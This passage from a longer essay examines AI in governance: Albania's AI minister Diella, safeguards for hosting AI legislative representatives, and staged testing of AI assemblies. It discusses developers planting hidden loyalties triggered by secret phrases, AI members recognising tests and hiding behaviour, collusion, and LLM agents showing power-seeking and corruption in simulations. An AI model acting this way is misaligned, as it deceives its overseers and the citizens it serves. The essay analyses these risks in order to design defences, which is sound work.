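Albania also has the nearest thing to an AI system in high public office. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister who would rid public contracts of corruption. Diella had started that January as a chatbot and then become an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama's reasoning that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and doesn't fear reprisals.

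Diella has little legal standing. According to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025), analysts read President Bajram Begaj's decree as giving Rama authority for Diella's "creation and functioning", but Begaj did not call Diella's role a ministerial post. His later decree naming the ministers left Diella out (Euronews Albania, *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*). When Diella addressed parliament, it used part of Rama's speaking time, which Rama justified by citing the responsibility the first decree had given him (Koha, *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*).

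According to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The agency also oversees the system, so its role is roughly that of a host. Pérez adds that no named person is legally responsible for Diella's decisions. An expert quoted in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) thinks someone should be legally responsible.

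As far as outsiders can tell, Diella makes no decisions. Rama said as much in Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*: "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" He has said that it will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW in February 2026 that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

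The agency was by then under investigation. Its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy went under house arrest in December 2025, according to Jushi's *SPAK also at AKSHI*. Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, and bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* describes alleged kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. Police arrested Ergys Agasi, one of the group's alleged leaders, on 26 August 2026 after a months-long search, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

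No court has convicted anyone, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Pérez reports no sign that anyone misused Diella. Because the software decides nothing, tampering with it would have gained little, so the case is poor evidence of what a dishonest host would do. The case does expose a gap in Rama's reasoning, because although technology may have no friends, the agency that runs it has managers and suppliers. If Diella had been choosing the winners of tenders in 2025, officials whom prosecutors accuse of rigging tenders would have been in charge of it.

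Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice are used for Albania's AI minister, Diella, says she agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but never agreed to become a minister. She is suing the government and Prime Minister Edi Rama for €1 million. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let her case go ahead, Ta Nea reports. A person who was emulated would have much more at stake than her face. If she agreed to let a copy advise on flood defence, the host would still have everything it needed to use that copy in another role without asking her.

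Rama still supports the idea. At the United Nations in September 2026, he presented Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

### Loyalties hidden in the members

A developer can tamper with AI representatives years before the assembly runs, whereas a host has to interfere while it is running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a few people at an AI developer could build systems that secretly serve them while appearing to obey the law and their official users. Because AI systems help to build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. The report is about small groups seizing countries, but an assembly of AI representatives would be an obvious target for the same method.

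Drift is unintended and tends to show across many subjects, whereas a hidden loyalty could have no effect until a crucial vote. A company that had supplied 40 of 100 members would need only 11 votes from the other members to win a majority, say on a law about its own liability. Its 40 members could represent their constituents perfectly on every other bill, and that record would make them harder to suspect.

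Tests would probably miss the loyalty. If it appears in one situation in a million, an examiner who tries 10,000 situations at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. The developer could also tie it to a phrase that no examiner would think of.

*Rapid fire governance* therefore argues that even a government that has the finished AI model can't trust it without auditing how the developer made it, including the training data and methods. Today a conspirator has to worry that a colleague will expose the plot. Once AI systems do most of the development, there may be no such colleague, so auditors would have to monitor the work constantly.

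AI systems could do the monitoring, but people would have to trust them first. Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which humans audit the first systems while people still build them, and those systems audit the next ones. A flaw at the start can pass down the whole chain. There may also be little time left to begin, since Fisher wrote in May 2025 that AI already produced more than 80 per cent of his code. He would run several chains from different developers and have each system audit the others. That helps against one corrupt company, but much less against a method of concealment that none of the systems can detect.

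Bostrom and Shulman consider a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between rivals. If both sides build one together, the more skilled side may hide something in it that the other can't find. They suggest letting the less skilled side design it and the more skilled side inspect it. In an assembly, the opposition could write the host's software and the government could check it, provided the opposition was able to write it.

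Emulations have no training to audit, but engineers would make them by scanning a brain, filling in what the scan had missed and correcting errors. The engineers could change something else while making any of these corrections.

### Shared keys and proof of what is running

Encryption can keep a host from using a member's saved state whenever it likes, but the parties must share the key so that none of them can use it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If the key should require two parties, it is set as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two parties can draw the line and read off the key, but one party alone learns nothing about it, because lines through its point cross the axis at every possible height. To require three parties, the scheme replaces the line with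 a curve that takes three points to determine.

If the key to stored members were split among five parties, the host could not restore or copy a member unless three of them agreed. A governing coalition holding three shares could still abuse the key, so a court should hold a share that is always required. Three parties could also paralyse the assembly by refusing to unlock anything. Splitting the key protects members only while they are stored. Ordinary machines hold a running member unencrypted in memory, where the host can read and alter her.

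Some processors already partly protect running programs. They encrypt the memory and can prove to an outsider what they have loaded. As a program loads, the chip calculates a fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the parties approved.

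This would catch a host that secretly installed different software. But the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to such chips have repeatedly found ways around their protections. It is also easier to verify the program that runs the members than the members themselves, because their memories legitimately change with every speech. The proof doesn't show whether the letters they receive are genuine, and the host can still switch off the power. Bostrom and Shulman add that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Encrypted memory, for example, would shut out an inspector as well as the host.

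### Several hosts, and what they cost in speed

Dividing the members equally among five hosts would leave each host in control of 20 votes in 100, still enough to decide a close vote. A stronger arrangement would run every member on three hosts at once and accept a result only when at least two agree. One dishonest host could then slow or edit its copies without effect. This triples the computing bill and makes the hosts wait for one another.

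They have to compare results before anyone hears a remark, or a false one could influence the debate before they caught it. The signal delay that limits live conversation applies to these comparisons too:

subjective wait = speed ratio × 2 × distance / 200,000 km per second

| Speed ratio | Hosts 20 km apart | Hosts 1,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.002 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
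| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |

At a speed ratio of 1,000, members who spoke for five seconds at a time would wait ten seconds after each remark if their hosts were in different countries. Waiting would take up two-thirds of their time and cut the effective speed ratio to about 333. Moving the hosts into one city restores the speed but exposes them all to the same police force and power cuts. At 12, the ratio that suited the invented emergency, members would hardly notice the delay, so a designer who accepts a modest speed can keep the hosts independent.

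Faster assemblies could check for tampering after the session. One host runs the session and records everything that reaches the members, then a second host replays it from the same saved states. If the first host edited any of the members, the two versions should differ. The second host needn't be fast, since the law won't take effect for weeks. It could replay a 44-minute session at a tenth of the speed in seven hours and 20 minutes, on much smaller machines.

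Replay would also stop a host from repeating a debate until it got the vote it wanted. Outsiders would draw a random number just before the session, and the software would use it to make every random choice. Running the debate again with the same number and letters would then give the same vote.

Replaying a session has practical difficulties. Processors that share a calculation may round numbers in a different order each time, and small differences can grow, so engineers would have to keep the order the same and lose some speed. A replay also reproduces forged letters, so senders have to sign the real ones. An emulation would live through the session twice, and should agree to that beforehand. If both hosts use the same software, one flaw may affect both. Bostrom and Shulman expect attackers to favour weaknesses that many systems share.

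### Inspectors that forget

An inspector who can read everything in the machines could learn every party's strategy. Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access but, like Hanson's sealed "safe", would let out only a yes or a no, in this case whether it had found a crime. It would then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. *Rapid fire governance* proposes much the same for audits of AI companies, with no memory kept when the audit finds nothing wrong.

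A dishonest official who chooses the questions can extract secrets even from yes-or-no answers, since twenty of them are enough to pick out one possibility from more than a million. The questions should therefore be public and the same for every party. The inspector also runs on a computer whose operator could save a copy of it before it forgets, so it should run on machines that neither the host nor any party controls.

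Even when forgetting works, it prevents inspectors from seeing patterns that develop over months. A host that slows one party by half a per cent each month may look innocent at every inspection. If an inspector wrongly clears a host, nobody can later find out why. The inspector should at least leave behind measurements such as running times and electricity use, which reveal little about what anyone was thinking.

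### Computing power and the power to stop paying

*Rapid fire governance* proposes a law requiring that Congress have as much total computing power as the executive. Otherwise the executive could run more AI agents than Congress could watch. The proposal addresses a weakness in the defences described so far, which all assume that someone has enough machines to carry them out.

Equal totals are a crude measure, though. If an executive uses nine-tenths of its computing for pensions, tax returns and weather forecasts, a legislature with the same total has ten times as much for politics. An executive could also hide capacity with contractors or in secret military programmes. And if both branches rent their machines from one company, equal shares protect neither from that company. A better law would guarantee the legislature enough computing to inspect everything the executive runs, on machines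 that the executive can't switch off.

Fisher's other provision, the power to suspend payment for the executive's computing, is useful only if it takes effect quickly, and service normally continues for a while after a missed payment. If the supplier allows 30 days before it disconnects a customer, AI systems running at 1,000 times human speed have 82 subjective years to find another supplier. The legislature would need a contract that required the supplier to cut off service within minutes of a valid order, and someone on site to confirm that it had. An executive that owned its machines could ignore the order unless the courts and the police were willing to enforce it.

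A fast assembly shouldn't hold this power over its own machines as well, or its members could vote themselves more speed. The human legislature should set both budgets.

### The inspector's order of work

Each check relies on the ones before it, so an inspector who finds a failure should settle it before moving on.

1. Ownership. Find out who owns the building and the machines, who pays for them and who could order a shutdown. The executive and the companies that supply members should not be among them.
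2. Keys. Have the parties unlock a harmless test file. The required combinations of parties should succeed, and every other combination should fail.
3. Machines. Count them, trace every cable and compare the electricity bill with the declared running time. Unexplained consumption may mean secret copies.
4. Software. Compare the fingerprint of the running program with the approved one, using equipment that the host did not supply.
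5. Saved states. Each member should start a session exactly as she ended the last one. If the fingerprints differ, somebody has edited or exchanged her in between, unless a published decision explains it.
6. Time. Use an outside clock to work out how much subjective time each party received. A gap of 1 per cent in a 44-minute session at a speed ratio of 1,000 comes to seven subjective hours and needs an explanation.
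7. Information. Draw 100 letters and reports from the members' records and ask the senders for the originals. Then ask other senders whether their letters arrived.
8. Replay. Have a second host repeat every close vote and a random sample of the remaining debates.
9. Origins. Audit the training of any new AI representatives, and the corrections that engineers made to any new emulations.
10. Members. Interview them in private on another host's machines, with their consent. A host that had edited a member could also have made her content.

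## Testing the assembly before giving it power

An inspector who has finished that list knows that the host is running the approved members honestly, but not whether they will govern well. Giving them power over a country before testing this would be reckless. A careful designer would take the assembly through four stages and give it formal power only in the last.

| Stage | What examiners measure | What counts as failure | Who decides to go on |
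|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated assembly: real members, invented country | Abuses of power, secret messages, and whether debate affects the votes | A serious abuse in any run, or the same votes without the debate | Examiners whom neither the builders nor the host pay |
| Shadow assembly: real questions, no effect | Agreement with citizens' panels on the same questions | It stands alone much more often than the panels do | The human legislature, after the panels have published their own report |
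| Advisory body | How often lawmakers take its advice and catch its mistakes | Lawmakers miss more than half of the errors that examiners plant | The legislature, then voters in a popular vote |
| Limited powers that expire | Results compared with the members' forecasts, and any change in behaviour since the shadow stage | Any attempt to widen its own powers, or worse results than a human committee's | The legislature; the powers lapse unless it votes to renew them |

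The thresholds are untested starting points. Builders could put AI representatives through all four stages today. Emulations would be harder to test even if they existed, because a simulated flood would deceive a person, who might believe her town was really flooding. She would have to agree to the test beforehand, and knowing about it would make the flood less convincing.

### What simulated assemblies have done

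*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, August 2025) describes a society of 17 AI agents that ran for ten legislative sessions. The agents were ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media outlet and a mediator. Each acting agent was a language model playing a character with a traumatic past, a hidden agenda and subjects that made it lose its temper. In the fourth session the budget fell short by 40 per cent. In the ninth, water ran low, and a rumour spread that a council member was diverting supplies to political allies.

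The researchers could vary three rules. Elections were either first-past-the-post or proportional. The charter was either minimal, with weak enforcement, or a set of principles in the politicians' instructions, such as putting public welfare first and letting minorities take part. Debate was either free or led by the mediator, which looked for common ground.

A program measured power-seeking by scanning the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for eight kinds of language, including proposals to silence the minority, bypass the legislature or suspend civil liberties. It weighted each instance by severity and combined them into a "Power-Preservation Index", on which a higher score indicates more power-seeking.

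| Average result, all under first-past-the-post | Minimal charter, free debate | Principles, free debate | Principles, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizens' welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The principles halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again. Under the weakest rules, one legislator threatened to cancel projects in her colleagues' districts one by one unless they passed her bill.

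These are large effects from a small study. Srinivasan and Patapati report only three of the eight possible combinations, with no results for proportional elections or for a mediator without the principles. They acknowledge that they ran each combination only a few times. The index also depends on the agents' wording, so an agent that learned from the principles to use polite language while grabbing power would have scored well. The researchers had also written ambition into the characters, some of whom could believe that "Power is the only currency that matters", so the high score under weak rules doesn't show that language models seek power unprompted.

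*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026), a larger experiment, also found that rules matter. It gave agents the roles of a treasury, a central bank, a parliament and similar bodies under three stylised systems labelled communist, socialist and federal. Another model judged 28,112 transcript segments for corruption and abuse. GPT-5 mini produced at least one failure in 30 per cent of runs under the socialist system, which spread authority most widely, and in 87.5 per cent under the communist one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did best under the socialist system, at 10 per cent, but did worst under the federal one, at 80 per cent. One small Qwen model produced at least one failure in every run under all three systems.

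Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of authority usually matters more than the choice of model. That seems right for the two better-behaved models, but the Qwen result shows that good rules aren't enough for every model. The researchers also tried light safeguards, which sometimes reduced failures but did not reliably prevent severe ones. They want such agents stress-tested before anyone gives them real authority.

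Rules can change the outcome even when nobody misbehaves. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin 2026), four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under five sets of market rules. They achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains when a central procedure matched all their bids at once, but only 56.4 per cent when they bargained in pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 per cent under the central procedure and 35.2 per cent when agents arrived one at a time and could accept or post offers. The study tested markets rather than legislatures, but examiners should assume that a test result applies only to the combination of model and rules that was tested. If either changes, the assembly should go back to the first stage.

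When an assembly drafts from scratch, its priorities also depend on the model running it. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran 40 assemblies that wrote constitutions for a community of AI agents, with one model playing all the characters in each. All 40 drafts prohibited "digital slavery". Beyond such common ground, half of the clauses from Z-AI's model concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 per cent of those from GPT-OSS. The drafts included provisions about humans only when the task asked for them. That is understandable in a constitution for AI agents, but a fast assembly that left humans out in the same way would be useless to its citizens. Ricaud and Galushko recommend the method as an aid to human lawmaking, not as an independent lawmaker.

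### Whether a simulation proves anything

A debate can look convincing and still have almost no effect on the votes. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had AI agents with Korean personas debate policy questions in groups of six. Over three rounds, between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed position, and they replied to one another respectfully and at length. The researchers then repeated the exercise with "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own words. For five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as after the debate.

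Jang and colleagues also tried to reproduce a real event. In 2017 South Korea asked a citizens' panel whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the panellists who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 after they had studied the issue and 59.2 after three days of deliberation. For each of six models, the researchers built 498 agents from real first-survey records. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model, but all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. All six could name the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the failure.

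Running a debate a thousand times faster is pointless if the members would vote the same way without hearing one another. Every simulated assembly therefore needs to be compared with a version in which each member reasons alone.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, would restrict the use of such simulations much more widely. They set three conditions:

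1. Nobody treats a simulation of marginalised people as a neutral technical finding, because the historical data behind it may itself reflect discrimination.
2. The people whom it simulates help to choose the scenarios and outcomes, check the results against their own experience, and interpret them. Asking for comments at the end isn't enough.
3. The official record names whoever made each important choice. Somebody other than the commissioning party validates the simulation, and affected people have a formal way to contest it.

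Luo and colleagues base their argument partly on the risk of misuse. A government could use a model of how immigrants behave to improve services or to plan deportations. Assembly members could likewise use the examiners' simulated voters to find the worst package that real voters would accept, so examiners should deny them access. Luo and colleagues also point out that nobody can check a forecast about a policy that was never adopted, and that a flawed simulation can gain authority just by entering the official record.

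Others are more hopeful. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study in emergency preparedness, found that simulations can become useful under specific conditions, as a complement to tools such as tabletop exercises. Researchers can also test simulations against past events. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) compares the result of simulated coalition talks with the agreement the parties adopted. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Kreutner and colleagues predicted votes in the European Parliament with a score of 0.793, where 1 would be perfect. But a model's training data may include accounts of these events, so the comparisons probably overstate its accuracy.

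Much of the dispute concerns simulated citizens, but an AI member in the first stage is the same software that would later take the seat. The examiners invent only the country around it. If it takes bribes there, that is good evidence against letting it govern anywhere. The examiners learn much less from good behaviour, because it may depend on how closely the invented citizens, lobbyists and crises resemble real ones, and Luo and colleagues' doubts apply fully to that resemblance. Failure at this stage can therefore be enough to reject a simulated assembly, but passing should lead only to further testing.

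### A shadow trial with 100 questions

The second stage is a shadow trial, in which the assembly answers real questions but its answers have no effect. Habermolt's agents already deliberate without effect, but a shadow trial also needs human answers to compare with theirs. In *Strengthening democracy*, Koshy and Mordue (2025) made a modest comparison of this kind. They had a language model read Canadian parliamentary debates and propose policies, then compared its proposals with the three bills under debate. The model drew its ideas from the legislators' own speeches, so its proposals were hardly independent.

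In a proper shadow trial, officials draw two citizens' panels by lot from the same population. The panels have no contact with each other, but they hear the same witnesses and decide the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a town should close its high street to cars. The fast assembly receives the same evidence, and the examiners seal its answers until both panels have finished. The questions should be new, so that no member can have already read the answers.

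If the assembly agrees with panel A on 71 questions, that figure means little by itself, because two groups of ordinary people also disagree, depending on who is in each group and who speaks persuasively. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, ran two citizens' juries of 17 people each with the same witnesses. The juries considered which of seven kinds of organisation should have access to patient records, and their final majorities matched on five. Ten people in one jury supported access for local authorities planning care homes, compared with six in the other.

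Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran two juries of 18 and got comparable votes in three of four scenarios. Across the two studies, the votes matched on 8 of 11 questions, or 73 per cent. Eleven questions are far too few to establish the true rate, but the figure can serve as an example.

| Who agreed | Questions out of 100 |
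|---|---|
| Everyone | 57 |
| The assembly and panel A, with panel B alone | 14 |
| The assembly and panel B, with panel A alone | 13 |
| Both panels, with the assembly alone | 16 |

The two panels agree with each other on 73 questions, and the assembly agrees with them on 71 and 70. The assembly differs from both panels on 16 questions, while the panels are the odd one out on 13 and 14. On this evidence, the assembly departs from the citizens' answers barely more than another group of citizens would. If the panels had agreed with each other on 95 questions, the assembly's 71 would have been a clear failure.

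A perfect assembly would not score 100 either. Call *p* the share of questions on which a panel gives the answer that the whole public would give after hearing the same evidence. If the panels' errors are independent, then

agreement between the panels = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 73 per cent implies that *p* is about 84 per cent. An assembly that always gave the whole public's answer would agree with each panel on about 84 questions, more than the 73 on which the panels agree with each other. An assembly that agreed with a panel on only 60 would give the public's answer about 65 per cent of the time, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

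With 100 questions, a gap of up to about 12 points between the assembly's score and the panels' could be luck. The trial could distinguish a score of 60 from the panels' score, but not reliably a score of 65. Examiners should also run the assembly several times on the same questions to see how often its answers change. But consistent answers aren't necessarily good. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) found that online juries were as consistent as individuals when they met again on similar cases, partly because discussion had hardened the initial majority's opinion.

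The human side of the trial would be slow. Van der Veer and colleagues' juries took five days to consider four scenarios. At that pace, one panel would need 125 working days, or 1,000 hours, for 100 questions, so organisers would have to divide the questions among 25 pairs of panels. That would take 900 people. If each received £525 in pay and expenses, as the jurors in that study did, the total would be £472,500, excluding venue hire. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the assembly could do one panel's 1,000 hours of work in one hour.

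### When the assembly stands alone

The 16 questions on which the assembly stands alone need the most attention. Suppose both panels vote to keep a small maternity ward open and the assembly votes to close it. Its members may have noticed that mothers are safer in larger hospitals, which the panels had no time to discover. Or they may have given too little weight to families without a car. The results would look the same whether the assembly had judged better or represented citizens less well.

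Examiners can learn more by giving a new panel of citizens the assembly's reasons and the best objections, then letting the panel vote. If the citizens now support closure, the members may have judged better. But skilful arguments also persuade people of false claims. As a control, the members should argue for answers they rejected on 16 other questions. If citizens accept those answers just as often, the test has measured only how persuasive the members are.

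The comparison has to use the panels' final votes. In Tully and colleagues' study, 17 of the 34 jurors became more willing to share health data over the three days, and 2 moved towards more patient control. An assembly that perfectly reproduced the jurors' views on the first morning could have disagreed with many of them by the end.

Later evidence may settle disagreements about facts, such as whether closing the ward will save three lives a year, but it can't settle disagreements about values, such as how much a shorter journey is worth. When the disagreements about values repeatedly go against the same people, such as tenants or those without cars, poor representation is the more likely explanation.

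Luo and colleagues would treat a simulation as having failed whenever it diverges from a community's reports of its own experience. That rule is sensible for claims about how people live, but it would be too strict for judging an assembly's decisions, because an assembly would then fail even when it correctly judged a policy whose effects the public had misjudged.

### Advice, then powers that expire

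An advisory body can have great power in practice. Tully and colleagues mention that Melbourne's city council asked a citizens' jury how to allocate a ten-year budget of A$5 billion, and was carrying out virtually all of its recommendations. The council may have done so because the recommendations were good, but lawmakers might also defer to a fast assembly because they lacked the time or knowledge to disagree. Luo and colleagues warn that a simulation meant to inform lawmakers' judgement can replace it in this way.

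During the advisory stage, lawmakers should write down a provisional position on each bill before they see the assembly's advice. Examiners can then count how often the advice changes lawmakers' minds and ask them why. Examiners should also plant errors in some of the advice, such as a cost estimate that is ten times too low, and reveal the errors before the vote. If lawmakers miss most of them, the assembly is in effect already making their decisions, and the trial should stop.

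The assembly's first real power should be small and reversible. It might distribute £5 million in grants for repairing flood defences over six months, while a human committee distributes an equal sum in similar districts. Citizens' panels would audit a sample of the grants, and the examiners would continue to monitor drift. The assembly's power would end after six months unless supporters made the case for extending it.

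### Good behaviour on trial

An assembly that behaves well in the early stages may still behave badly once it has serious power. Until then, its members have little to gain by cheating, and lobbyists have no reason to work on them. An AI member might recognise a test by its artificial details and change its behaviour to suit. A member with a secret loyalty would conceal it until there was a vote worth winning. Members might also coordinate secretly. Vedanta and Kumaraguru warn that agents who share authority can collude, shift blame and split up records in ways that can't be detected from any single action.

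A long clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the assembly makes 6,000 decisions without a serious abuse, examiners can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 2,000. At 6,000 decisions a year, that still allows up to about three serious abuses a year. This bound also assumes that all the decisions are equally tempting, but examiners can learn little from a thousand honest votes on drainage grants about how the assembly would vote on the supplier's own liability.

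Giving the assembly power in stages helps because its members meet real lobbyists and handle real money while the possible losses are still small. Suppose the sum they control starts at £5 million and doubles with every successful six months. It would reach £5 billion after five years, and the members would never control more than twice what they had already handled honestly. This would expose a careless or impulsive cheat early, but a patient one would behave perfectly until the sum was large enough. The designer should therefore permanently cap the sum based on what the country can afford to lose, however good the members' record is.

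Five years is also a long time to use the same language model. A replacement might behave quite differently under the same rules, so it should start at the simulated stage even if the old model had a spotless record. The examiners could reuse the shadow questions if they had kept the panels' answers out of any data the new model might have been trained on.

An assembly can practise by allocating a thousandth of a budget, but some decisions, such as starting a war or cancelling an election, can't be made on a small scale. No staged trial can prepare it for those decisions, so the human legislature should keep the power to make them.
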